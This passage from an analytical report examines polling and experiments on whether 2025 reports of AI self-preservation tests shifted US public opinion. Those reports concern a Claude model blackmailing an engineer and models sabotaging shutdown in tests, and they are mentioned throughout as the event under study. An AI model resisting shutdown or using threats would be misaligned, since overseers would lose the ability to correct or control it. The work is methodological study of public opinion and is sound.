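On loss of control, 84% agreed with a single statement that the risk is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. People who thought the risk was small but still wanted a law could not answer accurately. Separately, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control.

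All three items used an agree-or-disagree format, which tends to attract agreement. Elsewhere in the survey, the institute made people choose between two policies, and support for oversight ranged from 62% to 78%. It also asked the same people two questions that paired an identically worded ban on local data centres with different alternatives. The ban drew 57% support when the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative included guardrails. Changing the alternative therefore moved the result by 19 points without any news event.

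Both sponsors wanted to show support for AI regulation, so they had little reason to pay for neutral questions that might get less striking answers. Their interests do not make the figures wrong, and both published the wording of their main questions.

Neither poll can show whether the reports changed opinion, because neither has a matching result from before May 2025. The September figure of 63% might have been 50% or 70% in April, and support for an off switch might already have been 86% in 2015. If the AI Policy Institute repeats its question after a future shutdown story, its June 2026 result will serve as a baseline, but not a very sensitive one. With 86% already in agreement, persuading half of the remaining voters would raise the total by only 7 points.

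## Daily polling across the event and the problem of rival causes

The polls described so far compare waves that are weeks or months apart. Daily polling could show whether concern jumped in the days after 22 May 2025, and a jump over so short a period would have far fewer rival causes.

At least two daily American surveys included questions about AI when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Civiqs, an online polling company, ran the larger one but has published only the first and last readings. Jason Jeffrey Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, runs the other. He publishes every answer but interviews only 11 people a day.

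### The Civiqs trend

Civiqs interviewed 10,890 people from 26 April to 27 August 2025, an average of almost 90 a day. Its *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) gives these results for the start and end of that period.

| Question | April 2025 (%) | August 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a bad thing | 40 | 44 |
| AI is a good thing | 37 | 35 |
| AI is having a negative impact on the world | 43 | 49 |
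| AI is having a positive impact on the world | 20 | 18 |
| Unsure about AI's impact | 35 | 30 |
| Net trust in AI's safety | −43 | −46 |
| Use AI every day outside work | 4 | 6 |

Net trust is the share who trust AI to be safe minus the share who don't. In August that was 19% minus 65%.

Opinion worsened on all three subjects, and YouGov's negative share rose by 4 points over nearly the same months, so opinion probably did decline slightly. But the April figures are uncertain. Interviewing began on 26 April, so only five days and about 445 interviews fall in that month. Unless Civiqs also used answers from May to estimate the April figures, their margin of error is about 4.6 points, which is more than the rise in "bad thing".

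Part of the change came from a 5-point fall in the share of people unsure about AI's impact. Among those who gave an answer, the negative share also rose, from 66% to 70%.

The safety question is the most relevant of the three to the self-preservation reports, but its results changed the least. Net trust in safety fell by 3 points, while the balance of "good" over "bad" fell by 6 and the balance of positive over negative impact fell by 8. Net trust had less room to fall, since most people already distrusted AI's safety in April. Even so, a scare about blackmail and sabotaged shutdowns should have shown up in the safety answers first.

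Figures from only the start and end of a period don't show when opinion changed. The rise from 43% to 49% could have been steady from April, or it could have come in a jump on 23 May or after Grok's antisemitic posts in July. Civiqs' *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the company puts daily charts on its website and keeps some results for subscribers. No daily chart of the AI questions seems to be public.

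### How smoothing hides a jump

Even the daily chart might not settle the matter. A result from 89 people has a margin of error of about 10 points, so a chart of raw results would fluctuate too much to read. Civiqs therefore smooths it. Civiqs' *Research Methodology* describes a model that starts each day's estimate from the previous day's, then adjusts it to fit the new answers.

Suppose the model moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new day's result, though the real model is proprietary and more complicated. If the share who think AI's impact is negative jumps overnight from 43% to 49%, the estimate will be 43.6% after one day, 46.1% after a week and 47.6% after two weeks. On the chart, the sudden jump would look like a gradual rise over about a month. If the model also uses later answers to revise its estimates for earlier days, as many models of this kind do, the line would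 start to rise before anyone had read the story.

The raw interviews would be much more useful because a researcher could compare the people interviewed just before the report with those interviewed just after it.

### A turn in April

*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024; last updated June 2026) describes a survey that has run every day since 18 April 2024, and Jones publishes the raw answers. The survey asks people how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" and scores their answers from −3 to +3. The respondents come from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

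Average support was 0.99 in the first 30 days of the survey and 0.46 in the 30 days up to 31 May 2026. Jones fitted two straight lines to the series and used software to find where they met. In this fit, support rose by 0.41 points a year up to 18 April 2025 and fell by 0.98 points a year afterwards.

The standard error of that date is 19 days, which gives a 95% range of roughly 12 March to 25 May. The turn therefore probably came before the blackmail story, though 22 May is just inside the range. Jones calls this analysis speculative. It can detect only a change of direction, not a sudden drop.

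The turn was not detectable at the time. On 18 June 2025, two months after it, PR Newswire's *New Study by Dr. Jason Jeffrey Jones Tracks Daily Support for AI* (2025) reported that the public was "increasingly supportive" of AI, based on the same survey's answers up to April.

Anyone can check Jones's data for a jump on 22 May, but only a large one would be detectable. Two weeks of interviews cover 154 people. Judging by the spread of the answers, the margin of error for a change between two groups of that size is nearly 0.4 points, which equals more than four months of decline at the later rate.

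Another series suggests that opinion of AI worsened mostly after the summer. In polls of 1,000 registered voters by RMG Research for Napolitan News Service (2025), 28% thought AI programs like ChatGPT were bad for America on 23 and 24 July 2025, and 40% thought so in mid-December. The July figure was lower than the 34% of June 2023. These polls can't measure the effect of the reports because the series has no wave from spring 2025, but voters do not seem to have been especially alarmed two months after the first report.

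### Comparing people interviewed before and after

When a survey's interviews happen to fall on both sides of an event, social scientists have a standard method: they compare the average answers of people interviewed before and after it, and take the difference as the event's effect. *Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, 2020) reviews 44 studies that used this method and sets out what it requires. With the Civiqs data, one group could be everyone interviewed from 8 to 21 May and the other everyone interviewed from 23 May to 5 June.

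Comparing answers from before and after the event shows its effect only if two assumptions hold. The day on which people answered must be unrelated to their opinions, and nothing except the event can have made the later answers different.

The first assumption often fails because some people are harder to reach. Muñoz and colleagues cite the January 2015 attack on the French satirical magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, which happened during interviews for the European Social Survey. Satisfaction with the French government, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 0.88 points higher among people interviewed after the attack. But those people were also younger, better educated and harder to contact. When the researchers kept only interviews within 20 days of the attack and weighted the two groups to match, the difference was 1.07 points, so differences between early and late respondents do not fully explain the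 original result.

Civiqs should have less trouble with this, because it draws a new sample every day and reminds people who don't reply, so each day's answers come from a mix of quick and slow responders.

The second assumption is a bigger problem. A trend that began before the event can violate it, but only slightly over a short period. Civiqs' negative share rose by about a third of a point a week, so two groups interviewed two weeks apart would differ by about 0.7 points even without the event. Other news can also violate the assumption, and there was a lot of other news at the time.

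The event should also be a surprise, since people can react in advance to something they expect. The blackmail finding was a surprise. Anthropic chose the release date, but presumably for business reasons rather than because of what the public thought of AI that week.

Finally, the method works best when nearly everyone hears about the event, as the French did in 2015. Most people interviewed after 22 May had probably not heard about the blackmail test, so the average change across all respondents would understate any effect on those who had.

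The method also produces false alarms. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs*, which Frese presented at Harvard in February 2026, reports over 45 million placebo tests on surveys from 40 countries. A placebo test makes the same comparison around a date with no relevant event, so it should find a significant effect about 5% of the time. The actual rate was more than double that, mainly because the mix of respondents changed over the interview period and because opinions were already moving. Of the 44 studies that Muñoz and colleagues reviewed, only 11 checked for earlier trends and only 13 tested whether the event also seemed to affect unrelated opinions.

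### How large a jump Civiqs could detect

Two weeks at 89 interviews a day gives 1,246 people in each group. For an evenly split question, the margin of error is 2.8 points for each group and about 3.9 points for the change between them. Weighting would widen both margins. The table repeats this calculation for other periods. It also shows how much opinion would have to change among people who had heard the story to shift the overall result by the margin of error, if they were 20% of the population and nobody else changed their mind.

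| Days on each side | People in each group | Margin for the change (points) | Change needed among those who heard (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 267 | 8.5 | 42 |
| 7 | 623 | 5.6 | 28 |
| 14 | 1,246 | 3.9 | 20 |
| 26 | 2,314 | 2.9 | 14 |

The last row uses every day of interviews that Civiqs had before the report. These figures still understate how large a jump would have to be for the test to detect it reliably. The two-week test would detect a true jump of exactly 3.9 points only half the time, because chance would push the measured change below the threshold as often as above it. The jump would have to be about 5.6 points for the test to detect it four times out of five.

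The *Charlie Hebdo* study needed only 310 people because the effect was very large. Satisfaction rose by almost half a standard deviation, equivalent to a shift of nearly 25 points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. No one would expect a shift that large from a story about a chatbot test. A flat result in Civiqs' raw data would rule out a large change in public opinion, but not a rise of 1 or 2 points, which the reports could more plausibly have caused.

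A longer period makes the margin smaller but lets in more of the other news.

### A calendar of rival causes

One rival cause was a budget bill that the House of Representatives passed on 22 May, the same day as the blackmail story. The bill would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The table lists the main AI news from 20 May until Civiqs stopped interviewing, with the poll questions whose answers each item could have affected.

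| Date in 2025 | Event | Questions it could move |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Google presents new AI features, including Veo 3, which makes realistic video with sound | Deepfakes, creative work, AI's benefits |
| *22 May* | *Anthropic publishes the blackmail result* | *Loss of control, trust in AI's safety and ethics* |
| 22 May | The House votes to bar state AI laws | Regulation, trust in government and AI companies |
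| *26 May* | *The Irish Times reports Palisade's shutdown tests* | *Loss of control, trust in AI's safety* |
| 28 May | Anthropic's chief executive warns that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs | Jobs, AI's effect on society |
| 13 June | The *New York Times* reports on people whom chatbots had drawn into delusions | Dependence on AI, mental health, trust in AI's safety |
| 17 June | Amazon's chief executive tells staff that AI will shrink the company's corporate workforce | Jobs |
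| *20 June* | *Anthropic publishes* Agentic Misalignment | *Loss of control, trust in AI's safety and ethics* |
| 1 July | The Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop the bar on state laws | Regulation |
| 8 July | Grok calls itself "MechaHitler" | Bias, offensive content, trust in AI's safety |
| 23 July | The Trump administration publishes its AI plan | Regulation, differences between the parties |
| 14 August | Reuters reports that Meta's rules had let chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children | Children's safety, trust in AI companies |
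| 26 August | The parents of a teenager who died by suicide sue OpenAI | Children's safety, mental health |

Any of these could change people's answers to general questions about AI. In a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by Futurism, 71% of respondents worried that AI would put too many people permanently out of work, and 67% thought it would have consequences beyond human control. At least 38% must have given both answers. If one of these people moved from "equally concerned and excited" to "more concerned" that summer, their answer to the general question would not show which worry had grown.

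The dates rule out some rival causes. YouGov finished its June survey eight days before Grok's posts, so neither Grok nor Trump's plan can explain why more people were negative about AI in that survey. The negative share also didn't rise in the August survey, after both had happened. The lawsuit against OpenAI came a day before Civiqs finished, too late to affect its results. The warnings about jobs are much harder to exclude. Amodei gave his six days after his own company's blackmail report, so some people probably heard both stories together.

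YouGov's questions to workers provide a partial check on that explanation. In late June, 35% of American workers were concerned that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI, almost exactly the same share as in July 2023, March 2024 and August 2024. The warnings therefore did not make workers more afraid for their own jobs, though they may have made them more pessimistic about other people's.

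Trump's plan could have changed opinion without moving the national figure. Jones found that Republicans have been more supportive of AI development than Democrats since December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. If the plan pleased Republicans and annoyed Democrats, the two effects could cancel out. Researchers should look at each party separately before concluding that the plan had no effect on opinion.

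Some rival causes, such as growing use of AI, have no specific date. The share of 18- to 34-year-olds who used AI at least weekly rose from 19% in April to 24% in August, according to Civiqs. Growing use might be expected to make opinion more positive, because 72% of daily users thought AI was a good thing, while 55% of people who didn't use it in their personal lives thought it was bad. If the extra 2% of adults who became daily users had gone from the typical views of non-users to those of daily users, the balance of "good" over "bad" would have improved by about 2 points. It worsened by 6, so growing use may have hidden part of a larger decline. But Civiqs cautions that its polling can't show whether using AI makes people like it or liking AI makes people use it.

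Complaints about AI's use of water and electricity were also growing. The odds that Jones's respondents mentioned either one when explaining their answers rose about 6.5-fold each year. A gradual change like this would hardly affect a two-week comparison, but it could account for part of the difference between April and August.

### Separating the reports from other news

A researcher with the Civiqs interviews could use the calendar to choose better dates. Ending the comparison on 27 May would exclude Amodei's warning, but would leave so few interviews that only a jump of about 7 points or more would be detectable. Averaging the changes around two reports is more promising. The two weeks on either side of 20 June don't overlap with the two weeks on either side of 22 May, so averaging the changes around those dates would reduce the margin from 3.9 to about 2.8 points. Unrelated news would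 also be unlikely to shift opinion the same way both times, though the second jump might be smaller because some people already knew the story.

Interviewing the same people twice would remove any doubt about whether different kinds of people had answered. Bargsted (2025), in *The Longitudinal Unexpected Event during Survey Design*, proposes combining repeated interviews of this kind with the before-and-after method. They also make the comparison more precise, because most people give similar answers each time. If r is the correlation between a person's two answers, then

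margin for the change = margin with separate samples × √(1 − r)

If the same 1,246 people are polled before and after the report, and their two answers have a correlation of 0.7, the margin of error on the change falls from 3.9 points to just over 2. Civiqs invites its panel members to a new poll every few weeks, so it may already have some people's answers from both before and after the report. However, a first interview about AI could make people pay more attention to AI news, which would exaggerate the effect of whatever they then read.

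Interviewing the same people repeatedly doesn't rule out rival causes, because those people also heard about Grok and job losses. To separate the effects, researchers need to know who had heard the blackmail story. If concern rose by 8 points among people who had heard it and by 3 points among those who hadn't, the 5-point difference would be a reasonable estimate of the story's effect, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed equally. That is doubtful, because people who heard the blackmail story probably also heard more of the other AI news.

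A single survey after the event is even weaker evidence. One example is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults conducted from 29 September to 5 October and published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned about advanced AI. It asked what AI could already do, and counted acting to prevent its own shutdown as a correct answer. Fewer than half of the respondents got that item right.

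The pollsters sorted people by how many of 16 such questions they answered correctly. Among high scorers, 72% thought the risk of AI pursuing its goals in harmful ways was a good reason not to develop systems as capable as human experts, compared with 56% of low scorers. There was a similar gap, of 17 points, for the concentration of wealth and power, which has nothing to do with shutdown tests. High scorers were also more likely to see the benefits as good reasons to develop such systems, by 91% to 68% for curing diseases. They seem to have had more opinions of every kind about AI, so their greater worry can't be attributed to knowing about AI's behaviour or to any other one thing they knew.

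### Comparing related and unrelated worries

Muñoz and colleagues recommend testing an outcome that rival causes might affect but the event should not. If the reports raised concern, worries about AI escaping control should have grown more than other worries. YouGov's March and June 2025 surveys allow a rough version of this test.

| Answer | March 2025 (%) | June 2025 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
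| Very concerned that AI will end the human race | 14 | 16 | +2 |
| Little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions | 65 | 67 | +2 |
| Very concerned about misleading deepfakes | 58 | 63 | +5 |
| Very concerned about dependence on technology | 45 | 50 | +5 |
| Very concerned about loss of creativity and drive | 44 | 49 | +5 |
| Very concerned about less face-to-face contact | 41 | 46 | +5 |
| Little or no trust in AI to give accurate information | 43 | 50 | +7 |

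The two answers closest to the blackmail story changed the least, so the table gives no sign that the reports caused the gloomier answers. Veo 3, whose realistic videos spread widely online in the weeks before the June survey, is an obvious rival explanation even for the increase in worry about deepfakes.

The result is hard to interpret because few people were very concerned about extinction to begin with. A rise from 14% to 16% is an increase of one seventh, while a rise from 45% to 50% is an increase of one ninth. In relative terms, fear of extinction grew slightly faster than worries about deepfakes, dependence, creativity and face-to-face contact, but more slowly than distrust of AI's accuracy. The differences between these changes could also be due to chance. For evenly split questions with unrelated answers, the margin of error for the difference between two changes would be about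 8 points, and the largest difference in the table is 5. The true margin is probably smaller, since the answers are related.

The comparison also assumes that the blackmail story affected only the worries it was about. Someone who read that Claude had threatened an engineer might also have stopped trusting AI to give accurate information, or decided that people were becoming too dependent on it. If many readers reacted that way, the reports would have raised every figure in the table, and the rise would wrongly appear to have another cause.

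## What people say they fear and how much priority they give it

In all the questions described so far, the pollsters chose which worries to ask about. If the self-preservation reports had shaped opinion, some people should also mention AI acting on its own when they describe their fears in their own words.

In the summer of 2025, only about one in twelve of the people who told Civiqs why AI was unsafe named this fear.

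### The answers to Civiqs

In its daily polling, Civiqs asked people "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" and analysed 4,565 typed answers. It used AI to help sort them into 11 categories, and staff reviewed the results. It counted each person once, under the concern they expressed most strongly, and left out the few who did not think AI was unsafe or seemed unsure.

The largest group (21%) wrote about false or misleading output. Another 14% wrote about misuse by bad actors, 12% about a lack of control and regulation, 11% about dependence on AI, and 9% about jobs and the economy. AI becoming autonomous and deepfakes were each mentioned by 8%.

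Many in the autonomy group mentioned *Terminator* or Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in those films. One wrote that AI is "already trying to eliminate any limits humans put on it", and added that *Terminator* had not ended well for the humans. The word "already" could refer to the shutdown tests. But someone else in the group thought AI was not yet developed enough to be a problem and might become autonomous in 10 to 15 years, which suggests the reports had not alarmed that person. The first *Terminator* film came out in 1984, so people could have got the idea of AI turning on humans without hearing about Anthropic's or Palisade's work. Civiqs mentions blackmail only once in its account of the answers, as something criminals might do with deepfakes.

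Among the 12% who wrote about a lack of control, the answers Civiqs quotes are about companies that chase profit and governments that don't regulate them. Adding this group to the autonomy group would overstate how many people fear AI resisting its users.

Because each person was counted only once, the share who mentioned autonomy was probably higher than 8%. Someone who wrote that chatbots make things up and may one day take over would count only under whichever complaint seemed stronger.

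The larger problem is that Civiqs published only one figure for the whole period, so the 8% doesn't show whether the share rose or fell after the reports.

Civiqs could probably find out whether the autonomy group's share changed after the reports, because it knows when each person answered. If the answers were spread evenly over the four months, about 960 came before 22 May and 3,600 on or after it. The margin of error for a change in the autonomy group's share would be only about 2 points, roughly half the margin for an evenly split question, because small percentages vary less by chance than those near 50%. Searching the answers for "blackmail" and "shut down" would be a more direct test, since few people would have used those words about AI before the reports.

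### Earlier and later answers to Pew

Pew Research Center has asked people to explain their worries about AI at least twice. In November 2021, it asked the 37% of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI for their main reason (Pew Research Center, *How Americans think about artificial intelligence*, 2022). In June 2025, about three weeks after the first blackmail report, it asked a similar question of 1,515 people who rated AI's risks to society as high or very high, a group that made up 57% of adults. The 2025 figures below come from Pew Research Center (2025).

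| Worry | Pew, November 2021 (%) | Pew, June 2025 (%) | Civiqs, April–August 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI taking over, becoming too powerful or autonomous | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Lack of control or regulation | – | 8 | 12 |
| Misuse by people | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Job loss | 19 | 9 | 9 |
| Mistakes, false information or deepfakes | 6 | 18 | 29 |
| Dependence on AI | 7 | 22 | 11 |
| Privacy, surveillance or security | 16 | 3 | 7 |
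| Environment | – | 2 | 2 |

The top row hardly varies. People volunteered the fear of an overpowerful AI at about the same rate a year before ChatGPT existed as they did after the blackmail story.

That is only a weak reason to doubt a large effect. The 2021 group was smaller, so its 8% amounts to about 3% of all adults, compared with about 5% in 2025. Pew also asked about "concern" in 2021 and "risks" in 2025. The share citing job loss fell by half between the two surveys, though there is no other sign that Americans had become less worried about their jobs. If the change in question could cause that drop, it could also hide a real rise in another answer.

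Pew's 2025 category for human control is ambiguous in a similar way to Civiqs's. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) illustrates the category with a man in his sixties who expected society to be too slow to regulate AI. He was worried about legislators and did not mention an AI sabotaging its own shutdown. Kennedy and colleagues found that 61% of Americans wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, up 6 points since August 2024, but someone tired of customer service chatbots would say the same.

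Pew asked a different question both before and after the reports, and distrust of AI fell between the two surveys, the opposite of what a scare would be expected to produce. In August 2024, 63% of Americans said AI would never reach a point where they would trust it to make important decisions for them. In June 2025, 54% said so. The share who said it would reach that point stayed at 13%, so the shift was from a firm no to "not sure". Most of the ten months between the surveys came before the reports, so the reports may have slowed the shift, but they did not reverse it.

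### Jobs and the other fears on the list

Job loss came fifth in Civiqs's list but first in the largest survey of AI fears, which Anthropic (2026) paid for. YouGov surveyed 51,993 members of its online panel, aged 16 and over, from 1 November to 11 December 2025. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. Anthropic reported that 64% were at least "somewhat worried" about job loss, 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves, and 52% about misinformation.

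Anthropic did not give a figure for AI "going rogue" when it announced the results, but it said that at least a quarter of respondents worried about each harm and that only the top three harms worried a majority. The figure therefore lies between 25% and 50%. "Going rogue" ranked seventh at best, below the top three, criminal use, surveillance and terrorism.

Anthropic, which ran the blackmail test, is not a neutral sponsor. But it often warns about loss of control, so it had no obvious reason to want a low result for that fear.

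The gap in concern about unemployment, from 8% in Civiqs's answers to at least 25% in Anthropic's, is mostly due to method. People given a list tick worries they would not have thought of themselves, and they can tick as many as they like. The wording also matters, because Civiqs asked what made AI "unsafe", and most people probably don't think of unemployment as a safety problem.

The *60 Minutes* report on Anthropic aired on 16 November, in the middle of the interviews, but even this survey is too small for a useful before-and-after comparison. If interviews were done at a steady pace, the margin of error for a change would be about 0.9 points. About 4% of adults watched the report, so worry among viewers would have had to rise by more than 20 points for the survey to detect it.

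Fear about jobs then grew. McClain and Park report that in June 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 61% to 73%. In September 2026, Saad reported for Gallup in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up 7 points from a year earlier. Anyone attributing the rise in general concern between 2025 and 2026 to the self-preservation reports has to account first for these job fears, which are a more ordinary explanation.

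The poll with the most neutral opening question also found little sign of the reports. Slingshot Strategies ran it in March and April 2026, when the blackmail story had been in the news on and off for ten months. It asked people to say into a microphone how they felt about AI, without suggesting that AI was dangerous. A third were "concerned but mixed". Their most common worries were lack of regulation, job loss, and misinformation and deepfakes. The answers closest to the blackmail story came from a few people who said that even the builders of AI don't seem to be in control.

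Until September 2026, the backlash against AI centred on lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Loss of control became a much bigger public subject that month, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quit and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His warning drew 142 million views on X, and members of Congress from both parties called for action. Because this attention had a different cause from the 2025 tests, polls taken since then can't be used to judge what people made of those tests.

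### AI as a political priority

In The Argument's 2026 poll, 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two issues.

Those three figures imply that roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction ranked AI in their top two issues (2 of 27 points, since the other 25 were people who did not), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 of the remaining 73 points). Rounding could move the 7% by a few points either way. Believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have made surprisingly little difference to whether a voter called it a top issue.

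Gallup's *Most Important Problem* gives an even lower reading. The monthly telephone question is open-ended, and respondents can name more than one problem. Gallup has no category for AI. The closest, "advancement of computers/technology", never got above 1% from October 2025 to October 2026 and was below 0.5% in eight of those 13 months. In the July 2026 survey of 1,200 people, 28% named the government or poor leadership and 12% named immigration (Gallup, 2026).

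Some worries about AI may be counted in other categories, since someone who expects a chatbot to take their job might answer "unemployment". Unemployment and jobs together got no more than 3% in any month up to July 2026, so even if everyone who gave that answer had been thinking of AI, the total would have stayed around 4%.

Gallup's 2025 polls were well timed to test whether the reports affected public opinion. According to the trend tables in Gallup (2026), interviewing for the May wave ended on 18 May, four days before the blackmail result came out, and the June wave began on 2 June. Nobody seems to have compared the technology figures from those two waves. Any increase in June had disappeared by October, when the figure was below 0.5%.

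### Shallow concern or diffuse worry

The low rankings could mean that concern about AI is shallow. People may agree that AI could end humanity, much as they agree that an asteroid could, but spend more time thinking about prices. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives. In the same poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

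Shallow concern can deepen quickly, and Jain compares this to what happened with abortion. Polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling.

Alternatively, ranking questions may miss a worry that many people share but few rank first. AI also affects many other issues, so people who worry about it may choose the economy, education or crime instead.

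The figures are much higher when people rate each subject separately. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (Marketplace, 2026) covers a Chapman University survey in which Americans feared what AI might do to politics or the economy more than they feared climate change or cyberterrorism. Both polls came out in October 2026, when 1% of Gallup's respondents named technology as the country's most important problem.

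But respondents can call something important without giving anything up. AP-NORC's respondents were about as likely to want the government to prioritise protecting workers, and most also gave high importance to the environment and economic growth. The Argument's figures also fit poorly with the diffuse reading. If ranking questions were simply hiding a strong worry, people who expect extinction should still rank AI in their top two much more often than others do.

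Each reading may be right about a different fear. Worry about AI's effects on work, truth and daily life is widespread, and voters can express it through several other issues. They have fewer ways to express the fear of AI acting on its own, and so far that fear looks shallow.

### The votes against data centres

Local votes are a better test of commitment than polls, because they have consequences. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local ballot measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to CNBC's count, reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The result was not surprising, because Gallup had already found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and that 48% of all adults strongly opposed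 one (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*).

The opponents objected to utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Few people raised these subjects in the open-ended answers of 2025, when 2% named the environment to Civiqs and 2% to Pew. One person in Civiqs's environmental group explained that safety was not really the concern. People can therefore vote against data centers over a subject that few named a year earlier when asked what makes AI dangerous.

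The campaign arguments don't show why each person voted as they did. Someone frightened by a blackmailing chatbot may have welcomed any chance to vote against AI, but a ballot records only yes or no. Only a poll asking voters for their reasons could show how many voted for that reason, and no such poll seems to exist.

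## Experiments on exposure to AI-risk messages

Experiments that randomly assign people to read about AI risks can show whether the self-preservation reports could have raised concern. Whether the reports did also depends on how many people saw them, how closely those people read them, and how long the effect lasted.

### Headlines about catastrophe

The largest experiments on AI warnings took place a year before the blackmail story. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) recruited 10,800 different people through Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

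One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with the opening lines of its article. Other groups read five headlines about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in style.

In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various problems. They then realised that this question might conflate a problem's likelihood with its severity, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions. The table shows how the headlines about catastrophe changed the average rating. An asterisk marks changes that were still significant after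 correction for testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Scale | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
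| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. Worry about problems like bias, misinformation and job losses did not consistently fall, although critics of such warnings had feared they would distract people from these problems. The one sizeable drop, in May, narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in June. Immediate harms remained the bigger worry, and even people who had just read about existential threats thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than a catastrophe.

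An increase of 0.25 to 0.28 is about 6 or 7% of the range of a five-point scale. If the answers varied about as much as they usually do on such scales, that corresponds to a shift of roughly 10 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. This is a respectable effect for five headlines, but someone can decide that AI is capable of causing a catastrophe without expecting one or worrying about it.

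The headlines also raised ratings of immediate harm on the five-point scale, but only by about half to two-thirds as much. In YouGov's surveys of March and June 2025, by contrast, worry about deepfakes and dependence on technology rose by more points than worry about extinction. This is evidence that something other than the reports caused those rises, but it is weak because YouGov counted people who were "very concerned", while Hoes and Gilardi averaged ratings.

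### The Harvard event

An hour of argument seems to have a larger effect on newcomers to the subject. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and took questions for another 13.

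Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people gave a higher answer the second time, six gave a lower one, and 54 gave the same answer.

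The exact size of the rise is uncertain because people chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. Someone who moved from 59% to 61% would have switched from "40–60%" to "60–80%" and added 20 points to the total.

The audience was also unusual. Before Soares began, they were already far more pessimistic than the AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023, whose mean answer was 16.2%. They had also chosen to attend a talk with "everyone dies" in the title. People who came across a blackmail headline by chance could have reacted quite differently.

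Without a control group, it is unclear how much of the rise came from the arguments. People may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just applauded, even in an anonymous survey. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, results from the 89 who remained would overstate the effect. The organisers could have created a control group by allocating seats by lottery and giving both surveys, at the same times, to the people who didn't get one.

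Estimates rose by 12 points among the 15 people who had heard "a little" about the subject before the event and by 3 points among the 32 who had heard "a great deal". They fell by 4 points among ten self-described experts, though only two of those changed their answers. If the same holds for news stories, the people most likely to hear about the blackmail test were also the least likely to change their views because of it. But the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event. People who had just learned a lot may have rated their earlier knowledge lower as a result, which could explain part of the pattern.

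### Tests closer to the blackmail story

No published experiment seems to have tested the effect of the blackmail or shutdown findings on their own. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Between January and May 2026, 97 Americans read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. The paper cites Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, possibly as a source for the reading material. Even if the packet included it, its effect can't be separated from that of the other articles.

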